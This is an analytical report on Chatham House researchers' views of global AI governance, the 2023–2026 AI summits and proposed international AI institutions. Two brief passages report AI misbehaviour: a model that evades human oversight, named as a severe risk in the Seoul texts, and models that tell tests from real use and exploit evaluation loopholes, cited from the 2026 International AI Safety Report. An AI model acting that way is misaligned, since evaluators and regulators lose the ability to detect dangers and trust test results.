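# Chatham House on global AI governance and the AI summits, 2023 to 2025

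## Chatham House, its AI researchers and the events they responded to

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute in London. It publishes research on international affairs and hosts meetings on them for officials, business leaders and academics. After the US company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several Chatham House researchers began working on global AI governance, meaning the agreements and institutions that states might use to manage artificial intelligence together.

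Between November 2023 and February 2025, Britain, South Korea and France each hosted an international AI summit, while the United Nations convened an expert body on AI and negotiated a text on digital technology. In much of their writing, Chatham House's researchers consider what such efforts can get states to do when some of them, above all the United States and China, see each other as competitors.

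### How the institute works

Chatham House was founded in 1920, and George V granted it a Royal Charter in 1926. Its money comes from philanthropy, research grants and membership. According to its *Our mission and values*, the institute takes no position on policy, and its experts' recommendations are their own. A "Chatham House view" of AI is therefore only shorthand for what a handful of named people wrote, and they did not have to agree with each other.

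Their texts also received different levels of checking. Under Chatham House's *Our editorial standards*, reviewers inside and outside the institute read every research paper. Only internal reviewers read policy papers, which give quick advice on fast-moving subjects. Expert comments are short signed articles on breaking news. In-house editors work on them, but the standards do not provide for peer review, so a comment on a summit is best read as one informed person's view at the time.

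Chatham House runs more than 300 events a year, by its own count from some years ago. Members get priority for places, and a ballot sometimes decides who attends the most popular events. Most meetings are on the record. According to Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, only a small proportion are held under the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927. Under the Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was in the room.

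Closed roundtables of this kind feed into the institute's published work. Arthur Holland Michel's *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (2023) drew partly on an online expert roundtable that the institute held under the Chatham House Rule in March 2022. The arrangement lets officials speak candidly, but it also means that readers cannot tell which of the paper's ideas came from the roundtable, or who contributed them.

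### The programme and its people

Most of Chatham House's AI work comes from its Digital Society Programme, whose research areas include AI governance, data security, disinformation, the role of industry and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The team treats technology companies as centres of power that governments have to deal with much as they deal with one another.

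Papers from 2023 and 2024 carry the programme's earlier name, the Digital Society Initiative. The two names overlapped for a while; Marjorie Buchser's Chatham House biography uses both. The OECD's page *Marjorie Buchser* lists her as head of the initiative, and she is now a consulting fellow. In September 2025, Chatham House (2025) announced a new Global Governance and Security Centre under Samir Puri, which brings the programme's experts together with experts on international security, international law and global health.

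Alex Krasodomski directs the programme. He was research director at Demos, another British think tank, until 2022, according to his Chatham House biography. He also co-founded an AI start-up, CASM Technology. Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow who works on the geopolitics of AI governance. She previously worked in the institute's International Security Programme and, according to her Chatham House biography, is writing an Oxford doctorate on how companies act together in global AI governance.

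Rowan Wilkinson, a research associate, previously worked with the UN and international aid organisations. According to her Chatham House biography, she works on digital public infrastructure, the information space, technological sovereignty and AI governance. Holland Michel thanks her in his acknowledgements. Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval, a visiting International Strategy Forum Academy Fellow, studies "sovereign AI", a state's attempt to build or control its own AI capacity. According to his Chatham House biography, he previously spent most of a 15-year career in Mexico's federal government.

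Olivia O'Sullivan belongs to a different team, the UK in the World Programme, which she directs. The programme began in August 2022 and studies British foreign policy. Her Chatham House biography lists more than a decade in the British government, including work on its 2021 review of security and foreign policy. She still held the post in June 2026, when she gave evidence to a parliamentary committee (Chatham House, 2026). As a former British official, she is likely to see a British summit partly as an instrument of British policy.

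The longer texts on AI from Chatham House and its researchers are Holland Michel's research paper of April 2023, a 2024 collection of essays on governing AI internationally, and a 2026 paper on preparing for an AI crisis. Expert comments on the summits and the UN appeared between them.

### The summits and the UN texts

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to agree next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies build. The organisers capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries. The French government invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

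| Event | What came of it | Binding? | Who signed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI and the need to study them jointly; work began on what became the International AI Safety Report | No | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | A leaders' declaration and a statement of intent on AI safety science; a longer ministerial statement | No | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither |
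| UN advisory body, final report September 2024 | Recommendations from 39 experts to the UN and its members | No | The experts wrote it; states did not sign |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Shared aims on digital technology, and a commitment to set up a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | No | UN member states adopted it without a vote |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI; a platform for public-interest AI and a network to study its effects on jobs | No | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused |

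Nothing in the table is legally binding. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published with its companion texts, uses typical wording, in which governments "affirm", "support" and "aim". The leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models, and said they wanted a network to link them.

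The next day, the ministers went a little further and named severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon or one that evades human oversight. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe unless developers took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the text contains no penalty for missing that date.

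The French hosts then shifted the focus of the summits. President Emmanuel Macron presented AI mainly as an opportunity, and the leaders' declaration dealt with access, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The US and UK refused to sign it, for quite different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian states, apparently referring to China. US officials reportedly also disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

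Britain complained that the text did too little. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, the British and American objections conflict, since firmer provisions on governance might have satisfied Britain but would have been even less welcome to the United States. Of the three summits, only Bletchley Park produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed.

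### Where the programme started: four doubts about AI policy

Holland Michel's paper came out in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley Park summit. He was an outside author, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics and International Affairs who had earlier worked at the UN's disarmament research institute. After reading national AI strategies, draft laws and technical papers, he concluded that much AI policy rested on four assumptions that officials repeated more often than they tested.

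Holland Michel first objects to how governments commonly define AI, as technology that performs tasks which normally need human intelligence. He argues that this definition includes machines nobody has built, and that it encourages officials to weigh hoped-for benefits against documented harms as if the two were equally certain. Ireland's strategy, for example, mentioned that algorithms might make bail and sentencing decisions more consistent, alongside their implications for human rights. He writes that there was ample evidence for the harms but little for the benefits, and adds that more efficient fraud detection does not cancel out a false accusation.

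The technical half of this chapter is now badly dated. Holland Michel held that AI could imitate only narrow parts of human intelligence, and he left open whether the boom of early 2023 was just beginning or already fading. The boom continued long afterward, and general-purpose models have since far exceeded the limits he described. His advice about evidence holds up better, because a more capable system can still be unsuitable for a bail hearing.

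He disputes the belief that a state that gathers more data will get better AI. A diagnostic system needs records that resemble those of the patients it will serve, and even data from another hospital in the same country may make it less accurate. Populations also change after the data is collected. Collecting data also creates risks that a privacy policy cannot remove, because a later government can revoke the policy and keep the data. Copies can also spread beyond the collector's control. Microsoft withdrew a set of images of more than 100,000 "celebrities", many of them journalists, after it emerged that companies building surveillance technology had used it.

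In the chapter on ethics, Holland Michel disputes the idea that engineers can build fairness or accountability into a machine. He argues that developers can reduce bias but never remove all of it, and that no finite round of tests will reveal every way a system can fail. His larger point is that a secretive organisation will struggle to run an accountable AI system, and that a government that denies some citizens equal rights is unlikely to write fair AI rules. On this account, "ethical AI" may require reforms that have little to do with software. That is probably true, but it gives a regulator with a deadline little practical guidance.

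The recommendations are more practical. Officials should say openly when a policy rests on an assumption, ask whose interests it serves, look for alternatives and plan for the worst outcome as well as the best. Rankings of national "AI readiness" should include factors such as the rule of law and press freedom. Holland Michel criticises one such index for giving the mere existence of an AI strategy the same weight as the national rate of internet use.

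He also wants new systems assessed, perhaps by an independent body, before a state builds or funds them. The assessors would ask whether the promised benefit depends on a breakthrough nobody has made, what happens if the system fails, and whether a solution without AI would work with less risk. All of these are steps for governments and organisations to take at home, and the paper proposes no treaty or international body.

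The paper's remaining chapter, on the "AI race", is the most relevant to international cooperation. Holland Michel accepts that a company gains by reaching the market first but doubts that the same holds for states. He argues that a country with more AI than its rivals may have no net strategic advantage, because the systems still fail in critical functions, and that its citizens may be no better off. Belief in a race still does damage, because officials who hold it treat the possibility of a competitor getting ahead as a reason to exempt a project from the rules. Saudi Arabia's strategy, for example, set the goal of enacting "the most welcoming legislation" for AI.

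His brief international example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose member states have failed to agree binding rules on autonomous weapons, partly because some feared for their own technological development.

If a government thinks that whoever builds powerful AI first will gain a major advantage, it will also think it gives up a lot by accepting any shared rule that slows it down. If that advantage is as doubtful as Holland Michel says, a state gives up far less by accepting common rules, and could do so purely out of self-interest. He does not draw that conclusion himself, but later calls for cooperation depend on it.

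The weapons talks show how hard the argument for restraint is to act on. A government that believes in the AI race can refuse an agreement even if that belief is wrong, and Vance's speech in Paris suggests that the belief was still strong two years later. The argument also relies partly on the failings of AI in 2023. As the systems improve, being first may become more valuable, which would weaken that part of the case.

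The claim that governments in a hurry cut corners on safety does not depend on AI being weak, since skipped tests matter more when a system is powerful. Holland Michel's doubts about a race between states also do not apply to the race between developers. He cites researchers from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley who warned in 2022 that competition may push companies into "shortcuts on safety". A pact among states would do little to reduce that pressure unless it also changed what companies had to do.

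## What the AI summits could achieve, and the later verdict

The Bletchley Park summit brought together the companies that build frontier AI and governments that compete over it. Beforehand, Chatham House's researchers asked little of the meeting itself but a good deal of what might follow. O’Sullivan (2023) urged Britain to play a problem-solving role in governing AI in *AI Safety Summit*, a signed article of 29 September for the institute's magazine *The World Today*. About four weeks later, an expert comment set out how to tell whether the summit had worked.

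### Four tests for Bletchley Park

Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) appeared on 26 October, the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK AI Safety Institute. According to the comment, the summit would not deliver an international regulatory framework, and the British government was not seeking one. Unlike nuclear technology or space flight, AI was being developed mostly by private companies, so any regime would have to bind them and draw on their knowledge. The United States and China were competing, and institutions founded after 1945 already struggled with older problems such as conflict and climate.

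So the comment proposed a more modest standard. The summit and the new institute would succeed if they established a shared international understanding of the major risks, offered models for helping governments that knew too little about AI, and started a process that gave due weight to the Global South and other states with little AI capacity. Another test was whether momentum continued after the event, both in Britain and abroad. It would be a good sign if another country with similar AI strength agreed to host the next summit, or if a country with no AI capacity of its own became a hosting partner.

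These tests measure conditions for a later agreement, not whether AI has become safer. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but a series of summits could pass all four for years without changing what any company does. The comment also notes that every governance regime trades inclusion against speed, and wide support against the power to enforce rules, a difficulty that became more serious as the summits grew. Frontier AI makes both choices harder, because a few rich countries and companies can build it while the risks may fall on everyone.

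### What the panel wanted from the summit

A week before the Bletchley Park summit, O'Sullivan chaired an on-the-record panel at Chatham House whose members wanted different things from the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, had the most concrete plan. He said that nobody yet knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as intended, and that developers were racing each other instead of putting safety first. Treaties take longer than national laws, and even the EU's AI Act had taken years and did not yet fit frontier systems.

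Bengio therefore wanted governments to start with small steps. They would make developers register their largest models and the computing power used to train them, and would license these systems so that a regulator could withdraw permission for an unsafe one. The law would set only broad principles, leaving the regulator free to react as quickly as aviation and medicines authorities do.

He thought this was feasible because so few organisations were involved. By his count, only three companies could make the necessary chips, and the largest training runs had only a handful of possible owners. A government could, for example, ask questions about a sale of 20,000 chips before allowing it. He also wanted stronger legal liability for harm, to scare companies into spending more on safety. These proposals would have changed the companies' incentives directly, but no summit has made any of them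 binding.

Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, found the summit's focus on frontier risks too narrow. She argued that algorithms already affected people's lives and that existing regulators lacked the capacity to deal with them. Before the summit, her institute had argued for a broad definition of AI safety, counting discrimination in sifting job applications as a safety failure alongside self-driving car crashes.

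Bennett did not want separate processes for everyday and catastrophic risks, because both require a better understanding of the same models. She compared AI to cars. Society wants cars not to crash, but it also wants low emissions, seatbelts and parking rules, so no single measure of harm is enough. Her point is persuasive as a description of regulation but less helpful for planning a two-day summit, where each added subject takes time from the others.

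Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, raised a different risk, that people might worry so much about the technology that they failed to use it. She said machine learning had helped hospitals anticipate demand during the pandemic. But she did not argue against regulation. In a survey of about 4,000 people in Britain that her institute ran with Bennett's, respondents said laws and regulations would do most to help them trust AI, followed by the right to appeal to a person against an algorithm's decision.

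Katie O'Donovan, director of public policy at Google UK, argued that a meaningful summit had to include the companies because they had much of the expertise. Google had an interest in attending. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, agreed that companies had to take part but said they lobby constantly to shape the rules. She added that a company that follows official rules can shift some of the responsibility for its products onto the people who wrote the rules.

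O'Donovan also said that a wide range of countries should discuss principles and the evidence on risk, but that decisions about products and their use needed more thought about who had the expertise and resources. A related dispute arose later over how many people a summit should include.

### The invitation to China

Kleinman thought it would be "mad" to leave China out. She was more worried that China would stay away, leaving a gathering of American technology companies that already knew each other. In principle, she said, the hosts should invite even Russia and North Korea, though she accepted that this would not happen. Bengio wanted broad participation because everyone could lose if one country controlled the most powerful AI and then elected a populist government willing to abuse it.

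The invitation was contentious in Sunak's own party. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to him urging him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, supports Sunak's position, with reservations.

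Britain had described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge, kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network, and joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a wave of attacks in 2021. The comment nonetheless recommends a cautious "long game", because China had advanced AI, detailed regulations of its own, and experience of using AI tools in ways that illustrated the risks. China's presence would also have a tactical benefit, because it would make the summit matter more when several G7 leaders planned to miss it.

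China attended the Bletchley Park summit and signed the declaration. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, called its involvement significant but saw questions about cooperation with the United States. A year later, commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, reported that China's leaders had repeatedly praised the summit and that concern about catastrophic AI risks had grown among Chinese officials and experts. The summit may have contributed to that concern, though the timing alone cannot prove it. Inviting China also did not stop Britain from working with its allies, since the United States and the EU signed the same declaration.

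The benefits were limited, though. Chinese officials signed a general statement about risk, but China signed neither of the Seoul texts six months later. The United States also kept its restrictions on chip exports, which it had tightened shortly before the summit. The conversation with China justified the invitation, but Britain never became the mediator described in the comment.

### From Seoul to Paris

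In June 2024, after the Seoul summit, the Digital Society Initiative held a roundtable on whether approaches to AI safety were converging across the Atlantic and worldwide. Regulators, political decision-makers, and people from industry, civil society and research took part. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), published the following month, mentions the roundtable and deals with the same issue.

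According to that comment, states will never fully agree on what AI safety means. Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU all base their policies on risk, but they define levels of risk differently and place different duties on developers. China defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Governments can accept the same evidence and still disagree about which dangers matter, so "shared understanding" is a harder test to meet than it seemed in October 2023. The comment describes exchanges between scientists as more promising.

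The comment also calls on the organisers in Paris to commit to "meaningful inclusivity", because a handful of states, companies and prominent technologists still dominated the summits. It asked for scientists from more disciplines and countries. The French hosts did widen the meeting, but largely in other ways. Before the event, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the British research organisation GovAI, described the effects of the broader scope and attendance as uncertain.

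Two articles from RUSI, a London defence and security institute, suggest what went wrong. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the tight focus and limited participation of the earlier summits with France's plan for an AI equivalent of the UN climate conferences. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Paris organisers relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room, and there was also notably little talk of current harms. The wider agenda therefore did not give Bennett what she had asked for in 2023.

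Three days after the summit ended, Chatham House's podcast *After Paris* (2025) covered what was agreed there and why London and Washington had refused to sign. The institute's director, Bronwen Maddox, spoke with Krasodomski, Birgitte Andersen of Birkbeck Business School, and Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a co-chair of the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI.

### "Do AI summits work?"

The programme's researchers travelled to New Delhi for the fourth summit in February 2026. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which Chatham House published on the summit's third day, forecasts useful conversations but no meaningful agreement on governance, because the platform is "too crowded" and serves too many agendas.

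Indian officials were expecting a quarter of a million people at the summit. The programme covered seven broad themes, which the organisers called chakras, and safety competed for attention with promises to develop AI faster and spread it more widely. India was also using the event to attract business and present models trained on Indian data. A host can achieve all its own aims at such a summit even if the governance negotiations make no progress.

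The comment's alternative is "splintering to scale". Scientists, officials, developers and civil society groups would first work on a specific problem in a small expert or regional meeting. They would test a solution there and build trust in it, then take it to a large gathering where many more states could adopt it. The comment's examples include technical standards for AI safety, a list of "red lines" that AI must not cross, and an annual conference on safe and ethical AI that Chinese scientists also attend. Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland might champion the results.

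The plan still has a role for big summits, and the comment concedes that an imperfect summit is better than none. It also warns that small meetings can reproduce the same inequalities of power. The plan is weakest on how a small group's proposals would win over the major powers. All the examples are of people preparing proposals, and none is of an AI rule that began in a small group and then gained the major powers' support. Yet the comment itself calls any global agreement without Washington and Beijing a "non-starter".

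The forecast was right about the outcome. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes the New Delhi Declaration as largely aspirational, with wording drawn from earlier UN resolutions and no reference to frontier AI. At the same summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away.

### The record against the 2023 tests

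The best evidence that the summits produced a shared understanding of risk is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. In a commentary just after the Bletchley Park summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) rated his panel of scientists as more important than the new safety institutes. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to advise on the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Scientists from rival states can evidently agree on a summary of the evidence, but their governments shared an understanding of the risks only briefly. The United States did not back the report, and the New Delhi Declaration left out the risks that the Bletchley Declaration had been about.

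Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, which gave other governments a model to copy. The governments represented when the institutes' international network first met a year later were not those most in need of help. Swift (2024), in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*, counted representatives from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and Japan.

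Even well-equipped states remain far behind the companies. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, note that Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Most regulators cannot test frontier models themselves and rely on what developers choose to share. The institutes are an achievement, and some have access to models that no other public body has, but the knowledge gap that the 2023 comment called for narrowing is still very wide.

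States with little AI capacity gained a place at the summits but little influence over them. Bletchley Park had room for about 100 people, while the New Delhi summit, the first in the Global South, drew 600,000, according to Alanoca and Okolo (2026) in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*. Yet the New Delhi organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared, and the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. India also has a large technology industry, so its turn as host is weak evidence of how much influence a country without one has.

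Momentum looks like the easiest test for the summits to pass, because South Korea, France and India all hosted one after Britain, Switzerland is next, and governments have announced hosts through 2028. But participants' promises have become weaker. In Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In New Delhi, the companies promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker of the Seoul commitments, which found after the February 2025 deadline that six companies had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

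The 2023 comment also called for momentum in Britain, where there has been even less. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that the new government pledged to regulate AI but focused instead on attracting American investment.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues take a more favourable view of the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). The group of 14 includes Bengio and scholars of international governance. They see growing international engagement in Paris and New Delhi, and attribute much of the summits' weakness to organisation, because each host sets its own agenda and the series relies on a makeshift secretariat. They want a permanent secretariat, coordinated agendas, extra technical meetings and two tracks of participation, so that wider public involvement does not displace work on frontier AI.

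Velasco and colleagues' earlier memo, Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credits the summits' unusual format and regular schedule with securing the first concrete commitments. Both the memo and the Chatham House comment recommend that specialists meet in smaller groups. The memo would keep that work inside the summit series, where heads of government are already paying attention, while the comment proposes doing much of it elsewhere and bringing the results back to the summits.

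### Can a crowded summit reach a firm agreement?

Either plan depends on whether a widely attended summit can reach firm agreement. The texts became vaguer as the summits grew, but wider attendance may not be the reason, because American policy and the hosts' priorities changed over the same period. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that the United States did not want the Paris statement to mention existential risk or AI's environmental impact. In New Delhi, according to IAPS, the US delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI. Objections like these would have been just as damaging at a meeting of 30 people.

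A month after "Do AI summits work?", Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that better-designed summits could not overcome the conflicting interests of the main players. They put their hopes for rapid progress in governments' response to a future crisis. If they are right, the crowd in New Delhi worsened the problem but did not cause it. Smaller meetings could still produce standards and technical knowledge, but not a global agreement that the United States was determined to avoid.

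The meetings of summer 2026 included both formats but do not settle the matter. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that, within about six weeks, the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian and the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva. The G7 is small, but China is not a member, so G7 meetings cannot show what a small group that includes both the US and China might agree on.

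The Swiss summit in 2027 could better test whether wide attendance prevents firm agreement if the hosts ran a closed session on frontier AI alongside the open event, with American and Chinese officials in both. The closed session would need a specific goal, such as a common risk threshold with a deadline and outside checks on companies. If officials agreed on one there and the full summit adopted it, that would show that firm agreement is possible with wide attendance. If the full summit weakened it, the complaint that the summits are overcrowded would be much stronger. If the two powers could not agree on anything specific even in the closed session, the size of the summits was never the main obstacle.

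## Which international institutions AI might need

States that want more from each other than a summit declaration will need an institution to carry out what they agree. A Chatham House comment published just before the Bletchley Park summit names four existing institutions that AI governance might copy. Their powers range widely, from holding meetings to inspecting nuclear plants.

### Four models and one illustration

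The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons by comparing what they declare with what its inspectors find. An AI version would track essential inputs, most plausibly the advanced chips used to train large models. The comment mentions the objections that the nuclear system is itself under strain and that AI's inputs would be harder to monitor than highly specific nuclear materials.

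The objection about inputs is a good one. Scientists use the same chips for work unrelated to frontier AI, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, unlike plutonium. But Bengio counted only three companies able to make the necessary chips, so inspectors could at least start at their factories.

In September, Linford (2026) reported in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that twenty countries and the EU had asked the UN for an AI watchdog with the power to verify compliance. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, were not among them.

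The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves inspecting airlines to national regulators. It monitors the rules each state enforces and, according to the comment, certifies the states that meet international standards. Similarly, a small group of countries could agree on minimum standards for AI and then restrict AI imports from states outside the group. The group could start without every country's consent, and outsiders would have a commercial reason to join.

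The comment contains no specific objection to this model, but an obvious one is that a group without the United States and China would have to deny its own companies the best AI to put pressure on the countries that make it. The EU's market may be large enough to make that threat credible, but most countries' markets are too small.

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assess published research and report their findings to governments, but the panel has no regulatory power. According to the comment, Britain's AI Safety Institute might be a forerunner of a similar body, which would advise governments on the pace of AI development and the scale of the risks. Critics of the IPCC call it slow and point out that its findings aren't binding. Slowness would matter more in AI, because a report that takes several years to write would describe models no longer in use.

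The remaining model is a UN working group on information technology and cyber security, open to all member states. Its regular meetings have forced governments to acquire expertise and encouraged them to say publicly what they regard as responsible behaviour. Companies and civil society groups can also contribute. An AI equivalent would mainly help governments with few specialists. The comment acknowledges that the group is imperfect. The group's main limitation is that a state can attend every meeting without accepting any new duty.

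To illustrate the practical differences, suppose governments agreed that no company should release a frontier model until independent testers had checked it for dangerous capabilities. Under the IAEA model, international inspectors would visit the company to find out how much computing power it had used, in case it had trained an undeclared model, and to confirm that the model on sale was the one the testers had checked.

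Under the ICAO model, each government would pass its own testing law, and the international body would check whether the national regulator enforced it, without sending inspectors into companies. Other members could shut out models from a state that failed this check. An IPCC for AI would report which tests reliably detect which dangers, but it could not require any test, and governments would decide what to do.

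Inspectors and regulators would depend on this job, even though it sounds like the least useful of the three. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore escape notice before release, even if an inspector certified that the company had tested the model.

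### Jones's "CERN for AI"

*Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), published that June, covers a wider range of institutional models. Chatham House asked its network of experts for their big questions about AI, and the collection contains nine essays in reply, including the introduction by its editor, Krasodomski. He calls for new agreements, treaties and institutions, but the contributors do not agree on which ones.

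Elliot Jones, then a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, examines the case for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. European governments founded CERN in 1954, after Niels Bohr and other physicists lobbied for a shared laboratory to help rebuild European science. It exists largely because no single country could afford its equipment. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade.

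Jones's proposed laboratory would study AI safety and would not necessarily build its own AI systems. It would produce things that benefit everyone but that companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. Researchers from countries with little computing power could work there, as could scientists who would otherwise have little choice but to join a large technology company.

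Such a laboratory would need data centres and staff to manage relations with governments and developers. To study frontier models, it would also need privileged access to companies' best systems and training data. Jones thinks an international body might be well placed to negotiate that access, and could then compare models from rival companies in a way no single company can.

Jones looks to CERN's council as a model for governing the proposed institution. Each member state sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has a single vote, and decisions are made by simple majority. CERN's founding convention also gives it legal immunities and direct funding from governments. Jones argues that these arrangements protect CERN from political pressure and from capture by special interests. His example is the council's decision in March 2022 to suspend Russia's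 observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But that decision also shows that a war can affect a physics laboratory, so the example partly counts against his argument.

Jones gives almost as much space to the difficulties. Big scientific projects tend to run late and over budget, although a data centre, unlike a collider, can grow in stages. AI chips were also scarce. Some dangers appear only when people use a system in a particular setting, so researchers would not find them in a laboratory. A narrow focus on technical fixes could also distract governments from regulation. Most leading developers work in the United States or China, whose rivalry makes any new international body harder to found than CERN was after the Second World War.

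His most damaging point is that a laboratory that did not build the most capable models would depend on companies to share them, and would learn of problems late. Good researchers might prefer to work where the newest systems are, and safety researchers who left the companies could no longer watch for risks from inside. The companies also worry about leaks, since proper testing may require giving the laboratory a copy of the model.

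The comparison with CERN fails on ownership, because physicists have to come to CERN to use its collider, while companies own the frontier AI models. An international laboratory could build its own frontier models, but it would then cost far more and would join the race it was supposed to study. Otherwise it would need laws that compel companies to open their models, and Jones himself doubts that their voluntary promises will mean much without such laws. The United States would have to pass the most important ones, so the laboratory would avoid less of the political problem than it first appears to.

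Jones concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible way to advance some safety research. But he says it may prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary, and that ICAO, the IAEA or the IPCC may be better models.

European politicians soon took up the name but changed the purpose of Jones's laboratory, which was supposed to give countries a place to study the risks together. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. The Commission launched the resulting project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), in November 2025. According to Science|Business (2025), a news service on research policy, its core is €107 million in grants, and it links existing centres instead of creating a new one. It is meant to help biologists, climate scientists and others use AI in their research. A Commission official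 told the launch conference that the aim was to outpace the United States and China.

University groups welcomed the plan but wanted much more money. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, said that after three sessions on RAISE he still did not know what it was in concrete terms. Some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. *The RAISE trilemma*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed adding a central research hub to the network.

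At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and the Commission was recruiting RAISE's academic advisers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). CERN has since signed a statement of intent with the French developer Mistral, but *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model trained on simulated particle collisions. Neither project is the international safety laboratory that Jones described.

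### Whose rules, and whose models?

Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, favours the Council of Europe's convention on AI. He is not neutral, since he chaired the committee that negotiated it. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the convention in May 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Schneider compares AI to engines, which countries regulate through separate rules for vehicles, drivers and fuel rather than a single "engine law". These rules vary from place to place. The convention accordingly binds its parties to broad principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, requires periodic reports, and lets each party apply the principles through its own legal system.

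Schneider argues that this flexibility will attract more countries, and he cites earlier Council of Europe treaties on cybercrime and data protection, which support cooperation among about 100 states. He also admits that some Europeans had wanted to regulate private companies more firmly than important non-European governments would accept. Under this compromise, two countries could both comply while imposing very different requirements on the same developer. As Schneider describes it, the treaty would not by itself require a company to test a model before release.

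Arthur Gwagwa, a human rights lawyer and researcher at Utrecht University, objects to using Europe as the starting point. He thinks American AI emphasizes the individual and Chinese AI emphasizes social control. He sees EU regulation as a paternalistic imposition of another kind, because African states may have to follow it to keep access to European markets. He wants communities that suffered colonial rule to lead the debate on universal rules, and he wants those rules to draw on ubuntu, an African ethic of harmony and the common good.

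The two men agree on more than this suggests. Gwagwa also wants a human rights framework, and hopes for an "overlapping consensus" between Europe and the Global South. They differ mainly over who writes the first draft, and the record supports Gwagwa on this point, since none of the ten non-European states that took part in negotiating the convention was African. His essay is weaker on procedure. It does not explain who would speak for Africa, whose governments disagree about a great deal, or how the consensus would bind an American company.

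Other contributors focus more on who builds the models than on who writes the rules. Alek Tarkowski, director of strategy at the non-profit Open Future, wants developers to publish their code and models so that a few companies do not control the technology. He cites BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built openly and that works in 46 languages. Tarkowski opposes licences for developers because they could leave only the largest firms able to compete. Bengio, by contrast, had called for licensing on the Chatham House panel eight months earlier.

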